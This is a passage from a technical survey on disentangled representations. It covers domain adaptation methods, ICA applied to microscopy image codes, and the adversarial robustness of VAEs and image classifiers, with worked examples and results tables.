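Transfer may not require a separate coordinate for every factor. One theory of domain shift splits the representation into a block whose distribution is stable across domains and a block whose distribution changes. A predictor can then use only the stable block. This split resembles the one between causal and spurious features in work on adversarial attacks.

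Suppose we want to tell camels from cows. A hump is visible in 80% of camel pictures, and something that looks like one appears in 20% of cow pictures. These rates are the same in every domain, but the backgrounds and the share of camels can change. In the training domain, half the animals are camels, 90% of the camels stand on sand, and 90% of the cows stand on grass. The table shows the accuracy of a predictor that uses the hump, one that uses the background, and one that always predicts "cow".

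| Domain | Camels | Camels on sand, cows on grass | Hump | Background | Always "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Few camels | 10% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training on both cues would produce a predictor that follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, because the background is the stronger evidence. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10% when the backgrounds swap, while the hump predictor would stay at 80%.

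The hump predictor doesn't transfer properly to the domain with few camels. It still gives an animal with a hump an 80% chance of being a camel, but the correct figure there is

0.1 · 0.8 / (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2) ≈ 31%.

Its accuracy stays at 80%, but we could do better by answering "cow" every time. A stable relation between the label and the features isn't enough if the labels become more or less common.

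### What several domains can identify

A model has to find either block before it can use it. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it can do so using labelled images from several source domains and unlabelled images from the target domain. They assume that one smooth, invertible generator produces the images in every domain, and that the factors are independent within each domain. They also assume that the domain affects only the changing factors, each through its own monotonic function.

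The method keeps the changing block. Suppose a background factor with value t appears as 2t + 1 in one domain and 3t in another. Once the model has learned these functions, it can convert both back to t, and a single predictor can use t in every domain. The label depends on these converted values and the stable block, and its distribution must be the same in every domain.

With n changing factors, the theorem requires 2n + 1 domains that differ enough in how those factors are distributed. Each changing factor is then identifiable up to order and an invertible function of that factor. Under a further condition on how much the domains differ, the stable block is also identifiable as a whole. The factors inside that block may remain mixed with one another, but not with the changing factors. Together, these results determine the joint distribution of images and labels in the target domain, even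 though the target images have no labels.

Using several domains helps because it rules out mixtures of factors that would fit a single domain. Take a stable factor with variance 1 and a changing factor whose variance is 1 in domain A and 4 in domain B. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the covariance of the new coordinates is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 in A but (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in B. The rotated coordinates are not independent in B, so the model can exclude them. The theorem requires three domains in this case because nonlinear mixtures must also be ruled out.

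The theorem doesn't cover the camel example. The share of camels changes in one domain, and humps and sand occur together because both depend on the animal, so the two blocks aren't independent.

In simulations with two stable and two changing factors, the correlation between the learned and true changing factors rose from 0.67 with three domains to 0.80 with five, the minimum the theorem requires, and to 0.91 with nine. The tests on real images fit the theorem's conditions less closely. Kong and colleagues used four changing coordinates for PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The theorem requires nine domains for that many coordinates, but PACS has four.

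Their method still reached 93.5% accuracy on PACS, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method and 76.6% for a network trained only on the source domains. But most of the gain came from adding a loss that encourages confident predictions on the target images, which raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%. Adding the autoencoder loss, which is meant to recover the two blocks, then raised it to 93.5%. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the same two steps raised accuracy from 67.2% to 75.8% and then to 76.2%. These results are weak evidence that identifying the blocks causes the improvement.

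### Relearning what the background means

Many other methods discard the changing block. In *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) object that this wastes useful information. If an animal is hard to make out, the background may be the best clue to what it is. They prove that the best predictor for a domain has a lower expected loss if it uses both blocks rather than just the stable one, provided the changing block still carries information about the label once we know the stable one.

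The difficulty is to find that predictor without target labels. Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), a method from 2023, uses the stable block to relearn what the changing block means. In the domain with swapped backgrounds, only 10% of the animals on sand are camels. The hump predictor labels

r = 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 26%

of the animals on sand as camels. Let h₁ and h₀ be its accuracy on camels and cows, both of which we can measure in the training domain. We can then correct for its errors:

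p(camel | sand) = (r + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%.

This answer is correct and required no target labels. Sand is now evidence for a cow, and using the background this way raises accuracy from 80% to 90%.

SFB assumes that the probability of a label given the stable block is the same in every domain, which is false when camels become rare. Li and colleagues' method, Bias-Aware Generalization (BAG), relies instead on how strongly the stable features favour one label over the other. A hump is four times as likely on a camel as on a cow in all three domains, so

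odds(camel | hump, sand) = odds(camel | sand) · 4.

In the domain with few camels, the odds that an animal on sand is a camel are even, so a hump raises them to 4 to 1. Combining the two cues gives the right answer about 95% of the time there, compared with 80% for the hump alone. The paper also describes p(y | c)/p(y), where c is the stable block, as the same in every domain, but this is wrong when label frequencies change. For camels with a hump, it rises from 1.6 in training to about 3.1 here. Only the ratio of its values for different labels stays fixed, and the combined formula needs only that ratio.

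BAG trains an autoencoder to separate the blocks. It then trains a predictor on the changing block for each source domain and weights each predictor by how closely a test image's background resembles its domain. At test time, it updates the predictors with corrected labels from the stable block, as in the example.

The correction becomes unreliable if the stable block is nearly uninformative. Li and colleagues' error bound multiplies the estimation errors by 1/(h₀ + h₁ − 1)². This factor is about 2.8 when the stable predictor is right 80% of the time on each label, but 100 when it is right 55% of the time. The weighting by domain doesn't depend on the stable block, but it can only help if the target resembles one of the source domains.

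The table compares average accuracy when each domain in turn was the target. GMDG has the highest average accuracy of the other methods on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SFB | GMDG | BAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 78.0% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| Office-Home | 67.6% | 69.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

BAG outperforms GMDG by 1.9 points on PACS but by only 0.3 and 0.2 on the other two datasets. Its consistent improvement over SFB is better evidence that BAG's way of using the changing block helps, because SFB also uses that block and adapts to unlabelled test images.

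### Biological variation and batch effects

The same problem arises in practice in microscopy. Biologists disrupt a gene in some cells, stain and photograph them, and look for differences from untreated cells. But images also differ because of the microscope, the laboratory or the plate that held the cells. Researchers call these differences batch effects and can rarely measure all their sources.

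Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, tried to separate the two kinds of variation without labels. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the codes of OpenPhenom, a large pretrained masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They left the network itself unchanged.

Their theory starts from the part of a network that comes after the code, such as a decoder. Suppose this part stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If every successful training run gives the same outputs, then the codes from any two runs match after a rotation, reflection and shift, up to an error proportional to

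√(2L + L²).

The match is exact if L = 0. The expression equals 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion grows. ICA then whitens the code, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and rotates it until the coordinates are as independent as possible. This leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, again up to a small error.

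Nelson and colleagues call this agreement between runs statistical identifiability. They call recovering the true factors structural identifiability, which also requires that the generator nearly preserves small distances, the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Under these assumptions, the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data does not apply.

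On four standard image sets, ICA raised a plain autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. The score measures how far each coordinate encodes a single factor. These are best-case results because the researchers used the known factors to choose each model's settings.

The microscopy test used gradient-boosted trees, trained on 80% of the plates and tested on the rest, to tell cells with a disrupted gene from untreated ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of cells with a disrupted gene scores higher than a randomly chosen image of untreated cells (0.5 for guessing).

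| Disrupted gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.706 |

ICA gave the best result for every gene, with an average gain of about 0.04 over the original code and 0.03 over the random rotation. Most earlier experiments lacked the random rotation as a control, which isolates the effect of the choice of axes. That effect should be largest for tree-based predictors like those used here.

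In this test, the held-out plates were new only to the classifier. The encoder, OpenPhenom, had trained on the same image library, and Nelson and colleagues fitted ICA to patches from all of the library's images. This is the situation in which Dittadi and colleagues found the strongest link between disentanglement and transfer. Moving to held-out plates is also a smaller change than moving to another laboratory.

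To check where the biological information lay, the researchers compared predictions from the most useful 25% of coordinates with predictions from the rest. The area under the curve was higher for the top quarter by 16% in the original code, 29% after whitening and a random rotation, and 39% after ICA. ICA therefore concentrated the biological signal in fewer coordinates.

Nelson and colleagues interpret this as separating biology from batch effects, but those coordinates could still contain information about the plate. A more direct test would be to predict the plate from them and see whether accuracy falls to chance. Complete separation would be difficult with these data because some plates held only untreated cells, so knowing the plate helps predict whether a gene was disrupted.

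## Variational autoencoders under adversarial attack

An attacker picks the small change to an image that does the most damage, whereas a new plate or microscope alters images independently of the model. The attacked image need not resemble one from any domain. VAEs trained with disentangling penalties sometimes resist such attacks better than ordinary VAEs. The evidence suggests that this resistance comes from the noise and smoothness that the penalties introduce rather than from the separation of factors.

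### Three small examples

Suppose every input consists of three numbers, and the third is zero in all real data. The factors are the first two, so z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂. Consider the encoder

f(x) = (x₁ + 100·x₃, x₂).

On real data, this encoder recovers both factors exactly, so it is perfectly disentangled. But changing x₃ by 0.02 moves the first coordinate of its code by 2. The simpler encoder (x₁, x₂) gives the same codes on all real data, and this attack doesn't change them. Disentanglement scores are the same for both encoders because researchers compute them on real data.

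Suppose a factor has only a small effect on the input, as z₂ does in x = (z₁, 0.01·z₂). The encoder recovers z₂ by multiplying the second number by 100, so changing that number by 0.02 can move the recovered factor from −1 to 1. The encoder is still correct, because the altered input is exactly what the generator produces for z₂ = 1. But any predictor that relies on z₂ is fragile, and a code that left z₂ out would be safer than one that recovers both factors. Researchers who study classifiers call such cues predictive but non-robust features.

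The third example is the familiar rotation. A predictor that undoes it gives the same answers as before, even on adversarial inputs, so robust accuracy stays the same.

What does protect a prediction is a wide margin combined with little stretching. Let m be the distance from the code f(x) to the nearest code at which the predictor h changes its answer, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f. A change δ in the input moves the code by at most L·‖δ‖, so the answer can't change as long as

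‖δ‖ < m/L.

In the first example, suppose h returns the sign of the first coordinate and x₁ = 1. Then m = 1 for both encoders, but L is about 100 for the encoder with the extra term and 1 for the encoder without it. The guaranteed radius is therefore about 0.01 with the extra term and 1 without it. In the second example, storing 0.01·z₂ instead of z₂ would reduce L from 100 to 1 but shrink the margin by the same factor. Rotation changes neither m nor L.

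### Attacks on and off the data manifold

The attack in the first example leaves the data manifold, and the one in the second moves along it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined which of these ordinary attacks on classifiers do. (The title refers to telling the two concepts apart, not to disentangled representations.)

To know the manifold exactly, they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations. They then searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that caused an error. For each successful attack, they looked for the closest image that the generator could produce with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A rougher test on handwritten characters gave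 the same result.

Attacks along the manifold exist too. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing the factors instead of the pixels, while trying to keep the correct label the same. These attacks were much harder to find, and they made meaningful changes, such as rotating a letter or removing the tail of an 8. Classifiers trained on more images, from 250 up to 40,000, made fewer errors both on ordinary test images and on these attacks. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained classifiers.

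Adversarial training showed the same difference between the two types of attack. Training on attacks along the manifold improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially with few training images. Classifiers trained on ordinary attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

Resisting attacks along the manifold therefore depends largely on generalising well. If disentanglement helps a model generalise, it should also help against these attacks. But most attacks leave the manifold, and disentanglement does not constrain the encoder outside it.

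Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues showed in *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that good test accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, even in very simple settings. In one of their theorems, the data lie in short intervals around whole numbers, the label depends on some binary digits of the nearest whole number, and some training labels are wrong. A learner that uses the binary digits can't fit the wrong labels, and it makes no test errors, even under attack. A learner that uses intervals on the line can fit each wrong label by cutting out a tiny gap around that point. Ordinary test points almost never fall into a gap, so this learner also makes no test errors, but an attacker can cause errors on at least 10% of points. The representation matters here because it determines whether the learner can memorise wrong labels.

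### Turning one reconstruction into another

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, tested whether disentangling penalties protect VAEs. In their main attack, the attacker starts from an image x, chooses a target image t, and looks for a distortion δ that minimises

KL( q(c | x + δ) ‖ q(c | t) ) + λ·‖δ‖.

The first term pushes the encoder's distribution for the distorted image towards its distribution for the target, and the second keeps the distortion small. If the attack succeeds, the decoder outputs the target. In one case, an ordinary VAE turned a distorted photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into a face much like that of the magazine editor Anna Wintour.

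Willetts and colleagues trace this weakness to encoders with too little noise. If the clouds are very narrow, a VAE can work like a look-up table in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. Narrow clouds also leave gaps where training does not constrain the decoder, and an attacker can exploit them. Wider clouds overlap, so the decoder must produce similar images for neighbouring codes.

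To widen the clouds, they used the β-TCVAE, which puts extra weight on the total correlation

TC = KL( q(c) ‖ q(c₁)·q(c₂)·… ),

where q(c) is the mixture of the clouds for all training images. TC is zero when the coordinates are independent. On photographs of celebrities, this penalty produced wider clouds than the β-VAE's penalty did, and did less harm to the model's fit.

They also built the Seatbelt-VAE, a model with several layers of codes, and applied the penalty to the top layer. The decoder receives the codes from every layer. The penalty didn't help in an earlier design whose decoder received only the lowest layer, perhaps because an attacker then had to control only that layer.

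On dSprites, chairs and synthetic faces, attacks on the β-TCVAE became less effective as β rose above 1, although very high values often reversed part of this gain in robustness. For the Seatbelt-VAE, the loss the attacker tried to minimise was about ten million times higher at the largest β. This number is hard to interpret because the loss sums divergences over several layers and doesn't measure visible damage. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is higher when the attack fails, doubled.

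Classifier accuracy is easier to interpret. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the codes, before and after attacks with a target from a different class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Images | Model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% |
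| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

The penalised models kept much more of their accuracy. But the attacker tried to match the code of a target image rather than fool the classifier, and faced a penalty on the size of the distortion instead of a fixed limit. An attack on the classifier could have reduced accuracy more.

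Blurring might also explain the protection, because a decoder that reconstructs every image poorly will also reconstruct the attacker's target poorly. Willetts and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the attacked output and the VAE's normal reconstruction of the target each were from the target as β rose. The attacked output moved away faster, so blurring doesn't fully account for the gain. The difference was much less clear for attacks that aimed at the output image instead of the code.

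The researchers didn't attribute the improvement to disentanglement. For β-TCVAEs trained on faces and chairs, they found no simple relation between the disentanglement score MIG and the attacker's loss. A high MIG isn't necessary for robustness. The KL divergence between two distributions stays the same under any invertible map of the code, so rotating a trained VAE's latent space can change MIG a great deal without changing the attacker's loss.

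### A guaranteed radius for VAEs

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues worked out which properties of a VAE protect it. They first needed a definition of robustness, because a reconstruction has no class label that either changes or stays the same, and it varies at random with the noise in the code. They call a VAE r-robust to a change δ if the attacked reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within a distance r of the original one:

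P( ‖ D(μ(x + δ) + σ(x)·noise) − D(μ(x)) ‖ ≤ r ) > ½,

where D is the decoder. The margin R(x) is the radius within which the VAE is r-robust to every change. Their main theorem gives a lower bound for it:

R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p₀) / ‖J‖,

up to terms that vanish for small changes. Here σ_min is the spread of the cloud in its narrowest direction, and p₀ is the probability that the reconstruction lies within r when there is no attack. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. J is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the pixels, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

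This is a version of the m/L bound. Without an attack, a share p₀ of the cloud lies in the region of codes that decode to within r of the original reconstruction. In the worst case, the region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's narrowest direction, σ_min·Φ⁻¹(p₀) from the centre. A shift of that size leaves half of the cloud outside the region, so this distance replaces m. The norm ‖J‖ replaces L because it limits how far a small change in the input can shift the centre.

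Suppose p₀ = 0.9, σ_min = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed radius is 0.064. If we raise σ_min to 0.5 and p₀ stays at 0.9, the radius grows to 0.32. But more noise also scatters the reconstructions more. If p₀ falls to 0.6 as a result, the radius shrinks to 0.063, and if p₀ falls below 0.5, there is no guarantee.

The bound does not depend on how well the code separates the factors, and rotating the cloud changes none of its terms. Both encoders in the first example are perfectly disentangled, but ‖J‖ is about 100 for one and 1.4 for the other. With the same noise and decoder, their guaranteed radii would differ by a factor of about 70.

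r-robustness has a weakness as a measure, because it compares the attacked reconstruction with the VAE's own unattacked one, not with the input. A VAE that draws the same grey square for every image is r-robust to everything. The margin is therefore informative only alongside a measure of reconstruction quality.

### What the disentangling penalty changes

For a β-VAE with a given decoder, Camuto and colleagues proved that the best cloud is

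q(c | x) ∝ p(c) · p(x | c)^(1/β).

Raising β flattens the second factor, so the cloud widens towards the prior. Take a single coordinate with a standard normal prior, and suppose the image determines it with a Gaussian error of 0.1. The spread of the cloud is then

σ = 1 / √(1 + 100/β),

which is about 0.10 for β = 1, 0.30 for β = 10 and 0.71 for β = 100. According to the bound, the wider clouds are harder to attack until p₀ begins to suffer.

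The paper also argues that a higher β reduces ‖J‖, but the evidence is weaker. The argument uses an approximation of the β-VAE objective that penalises ‖J·x‖², which measures how the encoder responds along the direction of the image. In the first example, J·x equals (x₁, x₂) on all real data, whatever the coefficient of x₃, so this penalty wouldn't discourage the fragile encoder. The paper's measurements also conflict. Its main text reports that ‖J‖ fell as β rose on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but captions in the appendix describe it as rising on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

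Camuto and colleagues also tested the noise by itself, training VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to its spread in every coordinate. VAEs with more added noise had larger margins, and their codes still gave the original image a high likelihood under attack. Extra noise can therefore protect a VAE without a stronger disentangling penalty.

*Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses harmonic analysis to study how noise affects variational autoencoders (VAEs). It finds that noise in the code softly limits the decoder's Lipschitz constant, while noise added to the images gives finer control over the encoder's. The paper reports that controlling the two constants in this way makes VAEs more robust.

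Image noise would also correct the fragile encoder in the first example. Random changes of about 0.02 in x₃ would shift the encoder's first coordinate by about 2 and spoil the reconstruction, so training would tend to reduce the coefficient of 100. This may be related to Dittadi and colleagues' finding that adding noise to the encoder's training images helped transfer to real photographs.

Another approach is to limit stretching directly. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does this by setting fixed limits on the Lipschitz constants of its VAEs' encoders and decoders. For every limit tried, these VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE.

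Noise and smoothness can thus account for the gains that Willetts and colleagues observed. Pressure to separate factors during training could still have contributed. Measuring that contribution would require comparing VAEs with equal noise and smoothness but different degrees of disentanglement, which neither Willetts and colleagues nor Camuto and colleagues did.

### Attacks of a fixed size

Disentangling penalties did much worse in a later test by Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022, *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*). They set a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, and one of their attacks directly targeted a linear classifier trained on the codes. For the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, they tried β = 2, 5 and 10 and reported the most robust model, a choice that favours the penalties.

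The table shows accuracy under attacks that can change each pixel by at most 0.1. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and ColorMNIST gives each handwritten digit one of seven colours. The last column gives results for an ordinary VAE with the researchers' own defence.

| Task | VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | VAE with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8% | 11% | 5% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
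| ColorMNIST, digit | 4% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| ColorMNIST, colour | 6% | 21% | 6% | 68% |

The penalties gave almost no protection, apart from the β-VAE's gain on colour. Kuzina and colleagues also used an attack that changes the code as much as possible, and measured how similar the reconstruction stayed. The β-VAE did better than the ordinary VAE on MNIST and ColorMNIST but worse on Fashion-MNIST. The β-TCVAE, whose penalty more specifically targets dependence between coordinates, did not consistently help.

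The two studies used different images, but the difference between their attacks probably matters too. Willetts and colleagues' attacker had to reproduce the code of one particular image. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can move the code across any decision boundary, which is usually easier. The gains in the earlier study may therefore apply mainly to attacks that imitate a chosen target.

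Training the encoder against attacks appears to work much better. Kuzina and colleagues list published results for Smooth Encoders, which are trained this way. On the ColorMNIST digits, one version kept 89% accuracy at a limit of 0.1 but only 2% at 0.2, while another kept 92% and 87%. These figures are uncertain because Kuzina and colleagues didn't rerun the models. They suspect a mistake in the original papers, whose reconstruction errors were about five times as high as those of their own VAE.

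### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues' own defence leaves the trained VAE as it is and corrects the code afterwards. It starts from the encoder's code and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a form of random sampling, to move towards codes that are probable given the input:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c).

A small change to the pixels should barely alter this distribution, even if it greatly alters the encoder's output. The researchers proved that the distance between the corrected distribution and the encoder's original cloud has an upper limit with three parts. One shrinks as the sampling runs longer, another shrinks as the attack gets smaller, and the third depends on how well the encoder approximates the true distribution. The defence resembles the search Brady and colleagues used for new combinations, which adjusted a code until the decoder's image matched the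 input.

In the first example, the decoder maps the code (c₁, c₂) to the image (c₁, c₂, 0), and the attacked input is (x₁, x₂, 0.02). The code with the closest image is (x₁, x₂), so searching for the best match removes the attack completely. In the second example, the attacked input perfectly matches the image for the wrong value of z₂, so the search returns that wrong value. We should therefore expect this defence to help against attacks that leave the manifold but not against those that move along it.

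The defence roughly tripled accuracy under attack on MNIST and made reconstructions more stable in NVAE, a large VAE with many layers of codes. On unattacked images, it reduced reconstruction error but also lowered classification accuracy, from 90% to 76% on MNIST, from 78% to 56% on Fashion-MNIST and from 100% to 42% on the ColorMNIST digits. Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the defence doesn't reduce performance on unattacked images is therefore true of reconstruction but not of classification. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier had trained on the encoder's codes, not on corrected ones.

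The results in the table are also for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. When Kuzina and colleagues built the correction into the attack, they found it much harder to construct a successful one, but they accept that more sophisticated adaptive attacks might do better. This reservation is serious because new attacks had already defeated many defences by 2018. Only adversarial training had proved effective in practice by then, according to Stutz and colleagues.

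## Classifiers that separate causal or robust features from the rest

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to features that predict a label without causing it. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) observe that a small attack doesn't change what a person sees. They conclude that it must leave the causes of the label unchanged and alter other features that the classifier relies on. If a classifier separated the two kinds of feature and used only the causal ones, such attacks should fail.

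Defences that separate causal or robust features from the rest have beaten comparable forms of adversarial training by about two percentage points. But these defences also use adversarial training, and there is little evidence that the separation causes the gain.

### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, sort features by robustness instead of cause. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

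E[ y·f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2. The first number equals y for 80% of inputs and −y for the rest. The second number equals 0.1·y for 95% of inputs and −0.1·y for the rest.

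| Feature | Correlation | Under attack | Accuracy alone | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Second number, times 10 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 95% | 0% |

If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the most accurate predictor uses the second number whenever they disagree. Ordinary training therefore leads to 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack.

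To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For each image in CIFAR-10, they chose a new class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used the new class as its label. An image that still looks like a dog might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

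When they chose the new classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next one, so every dog was labelled a frog. A network that learned what dogs look like from these data would classify every test dog as a frog. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned from the small alterations, which contain information about the new class that also holds for ordinary images.

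This also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on alterations made for a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these alterations were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until the network gave the two images nearly the same code. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images without adversarial training. Under attacks with a total length of 0.25, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images and 82% for the adversarially trained one. Under attacks twice as large, the figures were 22%, 0% and 71%. Filtering the data recovered only part of the robustness, and it required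 an adversarially trained network.

A simple model in the same paper shows how adversarial training selects features without anyone naming them. Each feature has a normal distribution with mean y·μ and variance σ², and the best ordinary classifier gives it the weight μ/σ². Adversarial training behaves as if the variance were

½σ² + a + √(a·σ² + ¼σ⁴),

where a grows with the size of the attack. Suppose one feature has μ = 1 and σ² = 1, and a fainter one has μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.0025. Their ordinary weights are 1 and 40. With a = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, so the classifier depends far less on the feature that an attacker can easily reverse.

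### Robust features need not be causal

These results support part of the causal argument. Attacks can exploit features that predict the label, and a classifier that relies on them less is harder to fool. But the definitions of useful and robust features don't involve causes. In the two-number example, the first number could stand for the sand behind a camel, which fills so much of the picture that small changes can't turn it into grass, and the second for the fine texture of the camel's coat. Removing the sand because it is non-causal would then leave the classifier with only the coat's texture, which is fragile.

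Non-robust features also predict labels on new images, so discarding them reduces accuracy. The adversarially trained network in these experiments classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, 4.5 percentage points less than the ordinary one.

### Splitting off the traces of an attack

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, divide a classifier's code into a class-specific part, which should determine the label, and a class-irrelevant part, which should absorb the effects of an attack. Their method, DRRDN, repeats these steps during training:

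1. Make an adversarial copy of each image and encode both versions.
2. Split each code in two with a pair of small networks.
3. Train one classifier to predict the label from the class-specific part, and another to tell originals from adversarial copies using the class-irrelevant part.
4. Adjust the class-specific part so that the second classifier can't tell originals from copies, and the class-irrelevant part so that the first classifier can't predict the label.
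5. Reduce an estimate of the mutual information between the parts, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and train a decoder to rebuild the full code from both.

After training, only the class-specific part makes predictions.

DRRDN assumes that the non-robust part of a code cannot identify the class, but Ilyas and colleagues had found that their networks learned the classes mainly from non-robust features. DRRDN therefore removes signs that an image is adversarial, rather than separating causal features from other predictive ones.

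A theorem in the paper shows that, if step 4 succeeds perfectly, class-specific codes have the same distribution for original and adversarial images. This doesn't guarantee correct answers. If cats and dogs were equally common and an attack swapped their codes, the two distributions would match, but every answer for the adversarial images would be wrong. Protection has to come from step 3, which, like adversarial training, trains the classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels.

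There is some direct evidence that DRRDN's split into class-specific and class-irrelevant parts works as intended. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues recombined parts from original and adversarial images and classified the resulting codes. Accuracy was 99.3% when both parts came from original images, 99.0% when only the class-specific part was adversarial, and 95.8% when only the class-irrelevant part was. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the class-irrelevant part, which DRRDN discards.

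The contribution to robustness is less clear. Without the mutual-information step, accuracy under the strongest version of one attack fell only from 96.8% to 96.3%, still above the 95.7% of the best competing method. The paper doesn't test a version without the split.

### Content and style in CausalAdv

CausalAdv assumes that content, which determines the label, and style, which covers everything else, vary independently and together produce the image. Once the image is known, they become dependent. Suppose a pixel's brightness is the sum of content and style, which are each 0 or 1. If the brightness and the style are both 1, the content must be 0. Zhang and colleagues regard this dependence as the spurious correlation that attackers exploit. But using the style is harmless in this example, because subtracting it from the brightness gives the content exactly. A classifier becomes vulnerable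 only if it uses the style in a way that a small change to the image can disrupt.

The method first encodes an image as a representation r. A linear map W_c turns r into content scores, which predict the label. Another map, W_s, extracts the style and satisfies

W_s · M · W_cᵀ = 0,

where M is the covariance matrix of r. This makes content and style uncorrelated, and independent if r is Gaussian. CausalAdv then makes an adversarial copy of the image and minimises

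CE(content, copy) + λ·[ CE(style, copy) + CE(style, original) ],

where each CE is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the correct label from that part. With λ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training.

CausalAdv trains a second classifier to predict the label from style, with and without an attack, rather than training the network to ignore style. If the separation were perfect and content determined the label, this classifier would have nothing to learn. The extra term may therefore help simply by giving the shared network a second prediction task.

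### Gains over adversarial training

Both papers compare their methods with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and its adversarial copy. CausalAdv-M adds the style term to ordinary adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T adds it to TRADES. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change each pixel by about 0.03. For each method, it gives the lowest accuracy in the paper's main comparison.

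| Network | Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial training | 86.5% | 45.0% |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 84.7% | 49.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | DRRDN | 85.8% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CausalAdv-M | 80.4% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.4% | 51.4% |
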